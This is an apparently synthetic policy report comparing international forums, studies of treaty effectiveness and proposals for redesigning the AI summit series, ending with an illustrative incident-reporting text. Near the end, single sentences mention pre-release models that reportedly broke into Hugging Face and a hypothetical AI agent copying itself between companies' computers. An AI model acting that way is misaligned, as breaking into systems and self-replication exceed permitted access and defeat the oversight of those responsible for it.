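| UN Global Dialogue | UN, with two co-chairs | Shared by four UN offices | Every state | None in 2026 | Chair's summary | Second session in 2027 | 163 delegations; no commitments |
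| Internet Governance Forum | New host nearly every year | Small, funded by donors | Every state, companies and civil society | No agreed procedure | Messages nobody negotiates | Groups that work between meetings | Yearly meetings since 2006; influence hard to trace |
| WAICO | Permanent, in Shanghai | Planned | Open to all states, with Council approval | Consensus, then two thirds | Founding treaty | None yet | 38 signatories; not in force by November 2026 |
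| G7 | Fixed order | None; OECD helps | Seven countries and the EU | Consensus | Communiqué or short statements | Outside researchers and some OECD reporting | 80% compliance score for 2025 |
| G20 | Rotates among five groups | None; OECD and others help | 19 countries and two unions | Consensus | Declaration | Outside researchers and some official reports | 70% compliance score for 2024 |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Three governments, one of them twice | None | About 50, by invitation | Consensus, plus gift baskets | Communiqué and pledges | National progress reports | Over three quarters of early pledges kept |
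| Ozone conferences | Usually new each year | Permanent | Every UN member | Consensus, then a double majority for tighter limits | Binding limits | Expert panels, a fund and trade bans | Over 99% of controlled substances phased out |
| Climate conferences | Rotates among five regions | Permanent | 198 parties | Consensus | Treaties, national targets and yearly decisions | National reports and reviews | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions up by two thirds since 1990 |
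| Law of the Sea conference | UN, with one president for seven years | UN staff | As many as 164 states | Consensus, then a vote | One treaty as a package | Bodies created by the treaty | About 170 parties, without the United States |

The results in the last column can't be compared on one scale, because they include signatures, compliance scores and tonnes of chemicals. It is also too early to measure much at the UN Dialogue or WAICO. Still, only the ozone parties have come close to ending the activity they set out to stop, and only their system combines permanent staff, the option of a vote and penalties for staying outside. Ten cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. Studies with larger samples can help, although they mostly measure something slightly different.

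### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve what they are meant to. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise it for policymakers. The team looked for every quantitative study of a treaty involving more than two countries. It searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, as Hoffman explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

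The studies measured everything from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted their results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

This puts unlike outcomes on a common scale. But Z rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a treaty made much practical difference.

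Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which contains little about children, was associated with lower rates of child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with higher rates. But nearly every country has joined the children's convention, so researchers have few non-members for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

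The team also tested four kinds of procedure that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to make treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without enforcement, future treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort.

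That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers acknowledge that many of the treaties that showed no effect may lack rigorous studies. Governments also choose whether to accept enforcement, and those that do may already intend to comply. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty that worked, so a disappointing average can hide a large success. But it included trade bans, which fits the finding about enforcement.

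More encouragingly for summits, studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than when they measured from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave, but governments may also sign once they have already decided to change course. The review covered treaties, so its results may not apply to voluntary declarations.

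### Why some organisations last

International organisations cease to exist more often than their reputation suggests. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count of 561 founded since 1815, of which 218, or 39%, no longer exist. In that count, the defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and organisations with worldwide membership survived much better than regional ones.

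To find out what helps international organisations survive, Debre and Dijkstra followed a sample of 150 from 1815 to 2014. By the end, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had merged into another organisation. Secretariat size was the clearest predictor of death. They counted a secretariat as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff, enough to work on policy as well as organise meetings. Only four organisations with large secretariats had died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

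Their statistical model estimates the risk that an organisation dies at age *t*, given that it has survived until then. Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, it has this form:

risk(*t*) = baseline risk(*t*) × e^(β × *S*)

Here *S* is 1 for a large secretariat and 0 for a small one. For the period since 1945, they estimate β at −2.22. Since e^(−2.22) is about 0.11, an organisation with a large secretariat faced roughly a ninth of the risk faced by a similar one with a small secretariat. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence range of about 2% to 59% of the risk faced by the organisation with the small secretariat.

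Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They classed an organisation as small if historical sources described it but gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some failed organisations may therefore have had more staff than the data suggest, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large secretariat. They also acknowledge that a big staff may reflect strong support from member states, which would help an organisation survive anyway. Their data end in 2014, before most of the recent pressure from populism, the Trump presidency and emerging powers examined in *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025).

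Survival is a weak test of success, because an organisation can survive while achieving almost nothing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicted from their size, distance and other basic facts. About 52% were alive and 10% were dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which still operated but whose members traded less than predicted.

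Organisations were more often alive if their secretariats had real autonomy and if they were based in cities where people want to live. Gray scored autonomy from 0, for no independent institutions, to 5, where those institutions make most decisions. Gray rated cities by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its staff there, on the theory that pleasant cities attract better officials. Hardship pay is an indirect measure of staff quality, and trade is an even rougher measure of an organisation's work. Gray accepts that an apparent zombie may still be useful as a place where officials meet and exchange information, which is also the usual defence of the Internet Governance Forum.

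### Forums without a treaty or a staff

The G7, the G20 and probably the AI summits are informal intergovernmental organisations, a type that these two studies leave out. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define such an organisation as a group of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly, with shared expectations but no treaty or permanent secretariat. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2014), they argue that states choose informality when they want more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. If Hoffman's team is right, governments that choose an informal forum may be avoiding the enforcement that makes treaties work.

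Informal organisations last surprisingly well. Of the 149 that Vabulas and Snidal identified, only 19 (13%) had ceased to exist without a replacement by 2017. In an earlier dataset of formal organisations, 34% had ceased to exist. Another 36 of the informal organisations had become more formal, usually by adding a secretariat. Those that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average.

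This comparison overstates how durable informal organisations are. As Vabulas and Snidal point out, they are generally younger and have had less time to disband. Short-lived ones also leave fewer records, so researchers are more likely to miss them. The dataset also excludes conference series with a specific purpose and a limited life, apparently including the Nuclear Security Summits.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as informal. Vabulas and Snidal found an average of 24 members in informal organisations and 37 in formal ones. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* found the two similar in size, but it classes as informal any organisation founded on a non-binding document, whereas Vabulas and Snidal also require an informal organisation to have no secretariat.

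Rivalry between the great powers may be making informal forums more common. Biedermann and Stephen (2025) argue in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* that these forums are filling gaps left by traditional institutions because they are fast, flexible and free of constraining rules. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why states give some of these bodies more authority over time, even though their limited authority is one of their main attractions. A government that proposes a secretariat for an informal forum should therefore expect resistance from members who joined partly because the forum had none.

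### Staff, hosts and continuity

The continuity of a forum's work, at least, seems to depend more on a secretariat than on the host. Successive hosts of the AI summits, working without permanent staff, let the plan for risk thresholds lapse. The International AI Safety Report and the company reports under the Hiroshima Process have supporting staff and have continued through changes of host. This may reconcile the two sets of statistics, since leaders can go on meeting for decades without a secretariat but are likely to lose track of what they promised.

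The Nuclear Security Summits are the main exception, because Barack Obama and Laura Holgate gave them continuity without a secretariat. The Law of the Sea conference had UN staff but also relied on its long-serving president. A steady leader can apparently do part of a secretariat's job, but only until that person leaves.

Staff also can't make up for a host that refuses to do its part. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya declined its turn in the rotating presidency. Gray reports that its members did not meet in full again until 2012. The union had a secretariat, but that was not enough to keep the meetings going. In the G20, OECD officials can remind a new host of earlier promises, but they can't invite South Africa if the United States does not want it there.

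### Small groups and wide membership

People often say that small groups agree on more but bind fewer countries. The AI summits fit this pattern. Ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate research on AI safety, while the text that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi required almost nothing of them. Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have less effect, though they call the evidence suggestive. Their explanation is that when everyone must agree, negotiators weaken the text to accommodate more positions.

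Subject matter may partly explain why some treaties succeeded and others did not. The successful ones came through economic organisations such as the OECD and the WTO, while UN agencies and human rights bodies negotiated many of the others. The WTO has more than 160 members, so a forum with a large membership can still produce effective rules.

Small groups do not always agree. The seven G7 governments failed to produce a communiqué in 2025, while about 150 governments negotiated a detailed treaty on the law of the sea. Similar interests, or enough issues on which to trade concessions, seem to matter at least as much as the number of governments. Consistent with this, Debre and Dijkstra found that governments were more likely to replace an organisation when its members' votes in the UN General Assembly diverged, but that the number of members had no clear effect.

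A text agreed by a small group can also come to bind almost every country. The Montreal Protocol did so with the help of trade bans and money for poorer countries. The 2014 statement on nuclear security had neither and gained only four more subscribers.

### When a shared text brings forums together

A shared text reduces fragmentation only if others use it, which usually requires another body to adopt it. The clearest AI example is the G20's adoption of the OECD's AI principles in 2019. The action plans from the last Nuclear Security Summit show that this step can easily fail, because the bodies they were addressed to had their own members and procedures.

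None of the large studies tests this idea directly, because they follow treaties or organisations rather than trace wording from one forum to another. The nearest evidence comes from organisations that have closed. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets passed to other bodies in 21 cases. The International Institute of Agriculture, for instance, helped to shape the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. So a text or an office can outlive its forum, but governments would normally have to arrange the transfer, and these were major organisations with something to pass on.

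A rule can also spread without being adopted by another international body. In two cases, national or regional governments did more to spread a rule than any other forum did. The idea of company safety frameworks went from the Seoul summit into an EU code and a California law, while later summits ignored it. Countries also declared 200-mile fishing zones before they had finished the treaty that allowed them.

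Adopting a text may achieve little if it is vague. Governments have kept creating AI bodies since the G20 adopted its AI principles in 2019, and those principles did not settle which body should do what. A shared definition or reporting form would be easier to apply, because officials could check whether two bodies were following it.

### Monitoring, legal form and consequences

The evidence does not show that monitoring matters more than legal form. Hoffman's team found no link between a treaty's effects and its provisions for oversight or transparency. *Beyond Pledge and Review*, which compares the Paris Agreement's review procedures with those of other regimes, concludes that reviews alone give states little incentive to change policy significantly. The climate treaties' record on emissions fits that conclusion.

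Making a commitment legally binding is not enough either, since most of the treaties in Hoffman's review were in areas where treaties showed no measurable effect. Whether a government loses something by breaking its promise seems to matter more. It can lose trade or money, or it can lose reputation, as with the non-binding pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits. But many of those pledges were fairly easy to meet, and the pressure disappeared when the summits ended.

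Monitoring is still useful because nobody can penalise a violation without knowing about it. It works best when it doesn't rely on reports from those being monitored. Scientists traced illegal CFC production by measuring the atmosphere, whereas the Hiroshima Process relies on companies to report on themselves.

A treaty can oblige governments to keep meeting, an advantage that the statistics on treaty effects may miss. The amended nuclear convention did so after the summits' voluntary contact group had gone dormant.

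### Votes and planned endings

The evidence on voting is more mixed. The possibility of a vote probably helped ozone negotiators compromise. The Law of the Sea conference voted, but the United States has not joined the resulting treaty. A voting rule would probably not have settled the climate dispute over fossil fuels.

In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, organisations that allow majority votes were more likely to die in their first years than those that require consensus, but less likely to die after about ten years. Of the 60 with majority voting, 12 had died, at an average age of about 15. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable coalitions may take time to form. The finding is tentative because there were only 12 deaths, but it is a reason for caution about WAICO, which has a majority rule and has not yet begun work.

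Sunset clauses and other flexible terms are just as hard to judge. Cihon and colleagues think such terms have often worked, but Debre and Dijkstra found that sunset clauses, amendment clauses and easy withdrawal did not make organisations last longer. Survival is the wrong test for a sunset clause, though, because its purpose is to let members close an organisation they no longer need.

### Why such comparisons can mislead

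Ten forums are too few to separate the effects of the six features that the table lists alongside each result. Even if each feature could take only two forms, there would be 64 possible combinations. Permanent secretariats also tend to come with treaties, and informal groups tend to have neither, so it is hard to tell which feature led to a given result.

Researchers also study famous cases more than forgotten ones. The ozone treaty attracts attention because it worked, and the Law of the Sea conference because it produced a very large treaty. Many meetings that never produced a draft left few records. Including failures such as Copenhagen helps, but even Copenhagen is much better documented than a minor forum that stopped meeting.

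The hardest part of judging a design's effect is that governments choose the design with the problem in mind. They accept strict rules more readily when compliance costs little, as it came to for most uses of CFCs, and prefer loose arrangements when they expect to disagree. The design may then get credit for success that was already likely. Gray considers a similar objection, that governments might put an organisation in an unattractive city because they expect it to fail, and replies that few governments would pay for a building and staff if they expected nothing in return. For example, the Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was fairly prosperous by regional standards, and had trouble recruiting only after conditions there worsened. This reply is reasonable for organisations with offices but weaker for summits, since a host can gain publicity even if nobody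 carries out the declaration.

Comparing the same subject in two forums, or two subjects in the same forum, is more informative. Governments had more success with HFCs under the ozone treaty than in the climate talks, which suggests that design matters. But they were slow to phase out methyl bromide under the same ozone rules, so design has limits.

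## Proposals for redesigning the AI summits

Governments could redesign the AI summits without amending a treaty, since the series has almost no written rules. The most detailed plan is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a week before the Paris summit of February 2025. The memo reviews the options for hosts, staff, participants, agenda and frequency, and recommends an approach to each.

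The memo's thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio; Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's preparations for Bletchley Park; a policy strategist from Google DeepMind; and scholars from Beijing and Shanghai. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation. Some had worked on the early summits, which may be one reason they judged those summits successful. But they also warned that the focus of the series could drift, and it soon did.

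### What the memo recommends

| Choice | Options in the memo | Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; rotation among regions; joint hosts | Rotation among regions, with bids two years ahead | Switzerland and the UAE volunteered |
| Secretariat | Host's own staff; small lasting team; independent permanent body | Small lasting team alongside the host's staff | None |
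| Participants | Host invites; fixed membership; core members plus guests; every state | Two tracks, one with a core group | Host invites |
| Agenda | Host decides; parallel workstreams; three hosts plan together; steering committee | Multi-year roadmap, with a troika and a committee | Host decides |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; every six months or so; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting | 16 months from New Delhi to Geneva |

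Most of the recommendations are compromises. A fixed rotation is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready. Bidding shows which governments have the money and commitment to host, but it favours rich countries. Velasco and colleagues would therefore rotate the summit among regions and let countries within each region compete. They also worry that an independent secretariat would be expensive and that some governments would distrust whichever organisation housed it, as China might distrust the OECD. They prefer a small staff who stay for several summits and work with a team that each host appoints.

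Successive hosts would plan together as a troika, an arrangement borrowed from the European Union, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month agenda. A committee of core members would keep a multi-year roadmap. Between summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises and discuss the latest scientific report. The memo also calls for regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes, for example by coordinating meeting dates.

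### The core group of sixteen

The most contentious recommendation is to split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and produce any political declaration. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public, with a wider guest list and an agenda set by the host.

Velasco and colleagues suggest sixteen possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates took part in the discussion of testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit. Membership would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers and its experience with regulation. Members would review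 the criteria from time to time.

The Track 1 membership list fits badly with the rule that only Track 1 members could bid to host. Switzerland is not on the list, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit, even though the memo calls for neutral venues. Africa and Latin America have no members, so a rotation among regions would have to skip both. Governments could easily fix this by letting any country bid and having the core group choose.

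The memo also describes the leading AI developers as Track 1 participants in some passages and as observers in others. An observer could only comment, but a full member could block a text about its own products if the group worked by consensus. Velasco and colleagues don't specify how the core group would adopt a text. They also leave hosts with final authority over what their summits produce, so a host could still drop a subject that the committee had put on the roadmap.

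### What had changed by July 2026

In the update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) credit governments with naming hosts up to 2028 and bringing in many more countries. But they find that the series still relies on informal structures, agendas chosen by the host and an improvised secretariat, which they think limits its long-term effect on policy. They again call for two tracks, long-term staff, joint agenda planning and separate technical meetings.

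Governments are well behind the original timetable, under which they had six months to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat, and a year to settle the membership and the planning among hosts. They named India as the 2026 host within the six months, but didn't name Switzerland and the Emirates as later hosts until February 2026. By July the series still had no lasting secretariat or agreed core membership, and hosts chose their own agendas. The Emirates got about two years' notice, as the memo recommended, but the Swiss president announced the choice without a competition. Japan may want to host later, according to Swiss officials cited in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

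### The recommendations against the record

The evidence for having some permanent staff is good, since AI projects with their own staff survived changes of host, while the plan for risk thresholds did not. The evidence for a small team is weaker. Debre and Dijkstra's finding about survival concerned much larger secretariats, and the Internet Governance Forum's small secretariat has struggled. Still, a few people could remind hosts of earlier promises and keep the kind of archive that many G20 members wish they had.

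The AI summits have already tried something like a troika, in which the past, current and next hosts work together. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit after hosting the first one at Bletchley, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting the next in New Delhi. Seoul built on Bletchley's work, but France and India both dropped the risk thresholds from Seoul. The G20's troika helped India in 2023 but broke down when the United States shut out South Africa. A troika seems to help when the hosts already want similar things.

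The Nuclear Security Summits, whose hosts kept to one theme, are a fairly encouraging precedent for a roadmap, but the AI summits have no leader like Barack Obama to defend one. The roadmap would be stronger if it contained at least one item that hosts could not remove.

Regional rotation works tolerably well for the climate conferences, apart from deadlocks like the one between Australia and Türkiye. The memo's proposed vote among bidders would avoid such deadlocks, but it might turn the choice of host into a contest between American and Chinese candidates.

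The best precedent for interim meetings is the Seoul AI summit, which RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes as an interim summit. This smaller meeting produced both the companies' safety commitments and the ministers' deadline for thresholds.

The record on two tracks is mixed. The small group from Bletchley's second day later set up the network of safety institutes. But the plan for thresholds came from the larger group of ministers in Seoul, so wide participation did not prevent a specific text. The small group also left out China. A core group that included both China and the United States would be different and harder to run. The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest example of such a group working on a technical danger.

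Governments have hardly ever let companies help negotiate rules on their own products. Engineers from industry advise the parties to the ozone treaty but don't vote, and the first climate conference banned lobbyists from the floor. The closest model is the International Labour Organization, where employers help to adopt labour treaties. Governments hold half the votes there, and employers and workers hold a quarter each. The memo proposes no comparable counterweight to AI companies, which is a good reason to keep them as observers.

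### A narrower purpose

Governments could also improve the series by narrowing its scope. *The AI Summit Series*, an essay by Velasco for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, argued before the Paris summit that the series needed a niche. Velasco proposed that the summits give companies and civil society groups a real part, deal mainly with advanced AI, and closely follow the work of the AI safety institutes.

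Velasco's argument is mostly about attention. Senior officials and executives are invited to the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum, the ITU's summit and several others, and they will skip a meeting that offers nothing distinctive. Even those who come can't follow five workstreams at once. Broad agendas also strain hosts with few resources, and promises on unrelated subjects accumulate until nobody can keep track of them. She proposes a three-to-five-year strategy for the series and working groups that continue from one host to the next.

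The ozone treaty and the nuclear summits are both evidence for keeping the AI summits' scope narrow. But Velasco somewhat overstated the gap the summits could fill, because the Hiroshima Process already dealt with advanced AI in 2023, though without China. China's absence is also a problem for tying the agenda to the safety institutes. The Oxford memo, on which Velasco was the lead author, warns that relying too heavily on the institutes' network could make China, which is not a member, feel excluded. The institutes could supply the technical papers without deciding which countries are invited.

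### Critics of a core group

Many civil society groups think the series is already too closed. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but seldom let it help set the agenda or make decisions. They want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, and a standard procedure for collecting outside proposals and reporting what happened to them. They also fear that fewer people from developing countries will take part once the summit returns to Europe. Alanoca and Okolo note that Geneva is expensive and visas are hard to get, and call for funding for those who need it. They also warn about corporate influence, noting that almost half the speakers at the ITU's 2025 summit came from tech companies.

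*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in early 2025, proposes a rival design in which a steering committee drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society would set the agenda. Working groups with clear membership rules would take up subjects such as risk thresholds and "red lines", meaning uses or capabilities that nobody should allow. Hosts would need a record of work on AI governance and good relations with both the United States and China. The plan also suggests permanent staff, as the other design does.

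Developing countries are concerned partly about what a core group would write. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes New Delhi's approach as using voluntary initiatives to combine cooperation with respect for national sovereignty. A core group of sixteen members, none of them African, might strike a different balance and expect other countries to accept it.

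Supporters of a core group reply that everyone can already discuss AI at the UN, and that the New Delhi summit, which was open to all, produced a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". They have a point about the declaration, although the host's choice of theme mattered as much as the open attendance. The Law of the Sea talks suggest a better compromise, a small group that deliberately includes poorer countries. Three of the last four negotiators on seabed finance in those talks came from developing countries. Adding two or three members chosen by African and Latin American governments would slow the AI core group only slightly.

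### Critics who want another forum, or none

Other critics would give the work to the UN. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, argues that the Global Dialogue and its scientific panel are uniquely placed to propose compatible safety frameworks and common testing criteria with measurable indicators. But the Dialogue could not adopt anything at its first session, governments have since split over its purpose, and the panel has declined to recommend policies. A UN setting also does not guarantee an open process. After the July meetings in Geneva, Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute observed that an inclusive forum had still left out industry and citizens.

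Advocates of the UN can answer that its forums don't depend on the enthusiasm of a single host. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise proposed a middle position, in which the UN would coordinate existing bodies instead of writing new frameworks. This role seems about right for the next few years.

Supporters of competition among forums raise a different objection. If one series became the main place for rules on advanced AI, a hostile host could stall the whole subject. With many forums, an idea can advance elsewhere, as company safety frameworks did when lawmakers in Brussels and California took them up. Velasco and her co-authors reply that they want the summits to complement other bodies, not replace them. Small ministries would also benefit from knowing which meeting deals with what. But the objection is strong enough to count against any rule reserving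 advanced AI for the summits.

Some governments don't want a standing body. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the American endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the next summit, in Geneva, favours international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). China is more favourable to standing institutions. Its delegation in New Delhi promoted multilateral governance, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

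Reluctant governments can be reassured that a staff of three or four people maintaining an archive would have no power to regulate. The Oxford memo accepts that too much structure could destroy the political will that sustains the summits. A less formal start might suit Switzerland. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. The contributors, who were not a representative sample, wanted a few practical tools that other countries could reuse and a credible way to follow them up. They did not want a universal treaty process. Their approach would still require someone to maintain the tools after June 2027.

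### An illustration: one text, three meetings

To take an example that no government has proposed, suppose governments want a two-page text on reporting serious AI incidents. It would define a serious incident, list the facts every report must contain, set a deadline and ask each government to name a contact. It would leave out military AI, which the UN Dialogue cannot discuss.

Switzerland and the Emirates would jointly appoint one drafter, after consulting the Dialogue's co-chairs, and keep that person in the job until the end of the 2028 summit. The drafter would hold a single negotiating text, and any government could propose changes to it. Companies and civil society groups could comment publicly but not block anything. The drafter would accept a change only if it had wide support, and would publish the reasons.

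| Stage | What happens | State of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Drafter sends a first version to all UN members and collects comments | Open to changes |
| New York, 3–4 May 2027 | Governments discuss it; co-chairs record support and objections | No line-by-line editing |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Willing governments endorse it for a one-year trial | Closed a week before |
| Until the 2028 summit | Companies and safety institutes try the form on past incidents; officials hold one interim meeting | Open to changes |
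| UAE, 2028 | Governments endorse a revised version and choose an organisation to maintain it | Closed at the summit |

The Geneva summit starts only 48 days after the New York session ends, so the first version would have to exist before that session. The endorsement in Geneva would work like a "gift basket", a joint commitment by the countries that choose to join, so it would not need consensus.

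The text would mostly refer to existing rules. The OECD has a taxonomy of incidents, California's AI safety law (SB 53) covers four categories of risk, and the Hiroshima framework includes questions for companies about how they handle incidents. The text would cite a dated version of each, so that an amendment in California would not automatically change an international commitment. An annex would show which questions on the different forms correspond, so that a company could prepare one report for several authorities.

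The drafter would have to settle some differences, such as the deadline for reports. California generally allows 15 days, while New York's law allows 72 hours, so the drafter could propose a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days. The definition of an incident would also need care, because one that covered only released products would miss what happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing before release broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

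If the United States refused to endorse the text, the others could go ahead. American developers would still have to report under state and European law, but the federal government would not have to share what it knew. A Chinese refusal would be harder to compensate for, because few other governments have much legal authority over Chinese developers. In either case, the drafter should leave the text open for later endorsement and keep inviting that country's technical officials. Participants in the July discussion thought the two powers might cooperate on incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download. If both refused, the text would be of limited use, and it would make more sense to hand the form to the safety institutes and try again later.

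The Emirates could also lose interest, since no rule requires a host to continue its predecessor's work. Before the Geneva summit ends, Switzerland could reduce that risk by getting the Emirates to announce a session on the text.

### Yearly meetings and faster systems

The gaps between the AI summits have grown from under seven months to nearly nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. Meanwhile, the UN's scientific panel finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If *m* is the number of months between two summits and *d* is the doubling time, that length grows by a factor of

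growth = 2^(*m* ÷ *d*)

New Delhi and Geneva are 16 months apart (*m* = 16), so the tasks agents can complete would become about five times longer between the two summits if *d* is seven, and sixteen times longer if *d* is four. They would become three to eight times longer between yearly summits, and roughly two to three times longer between meetings held every six months. These figures describe one kind of ability, not danger in general, but they suggest that a rule written for particular models would probably be out of date by the time leaders endorsed it.

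National governments have moved faster than the summits. In June 2026 the United States set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. The same summer, with the next summit almost a year away, the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and partner countries began asking for reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

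Holding summits more often would help only up to a point. Velasco and colleagues note that frequent summits leave countries too little time to keep earlier promises and are hardest on those with small staffs. In the July discussion, several participants favoured continuous assessment of AI systems, which is a job for technical bodies. Scientists can also publish more often than leaders meet. The International AI Safety Report had two short updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions, and the UN panel plans briefs on single subjects between its yearly reports.

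Governments can make summit texts last longer by separating the parts that change slowly from those that change fast. Defining advanced AI as systems that match the most powerful of the day, rather than by a fixed amount of computing power, keeps the definition from going out of date. Lists of tests and reporting forms could sit in an annex that experts revise between summits, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone tighten limits without a new treaty. Governments would have to agree in advance on what the experts may change, and some would refuse.

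Even the best annex would not help during an emergency. G20 leaders met two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, which was quick for a summit but would be too slow to deal with an AI agent copying itself between companies' computers. For emergencies like that, each government needs an official whom the others can telephone the same day.
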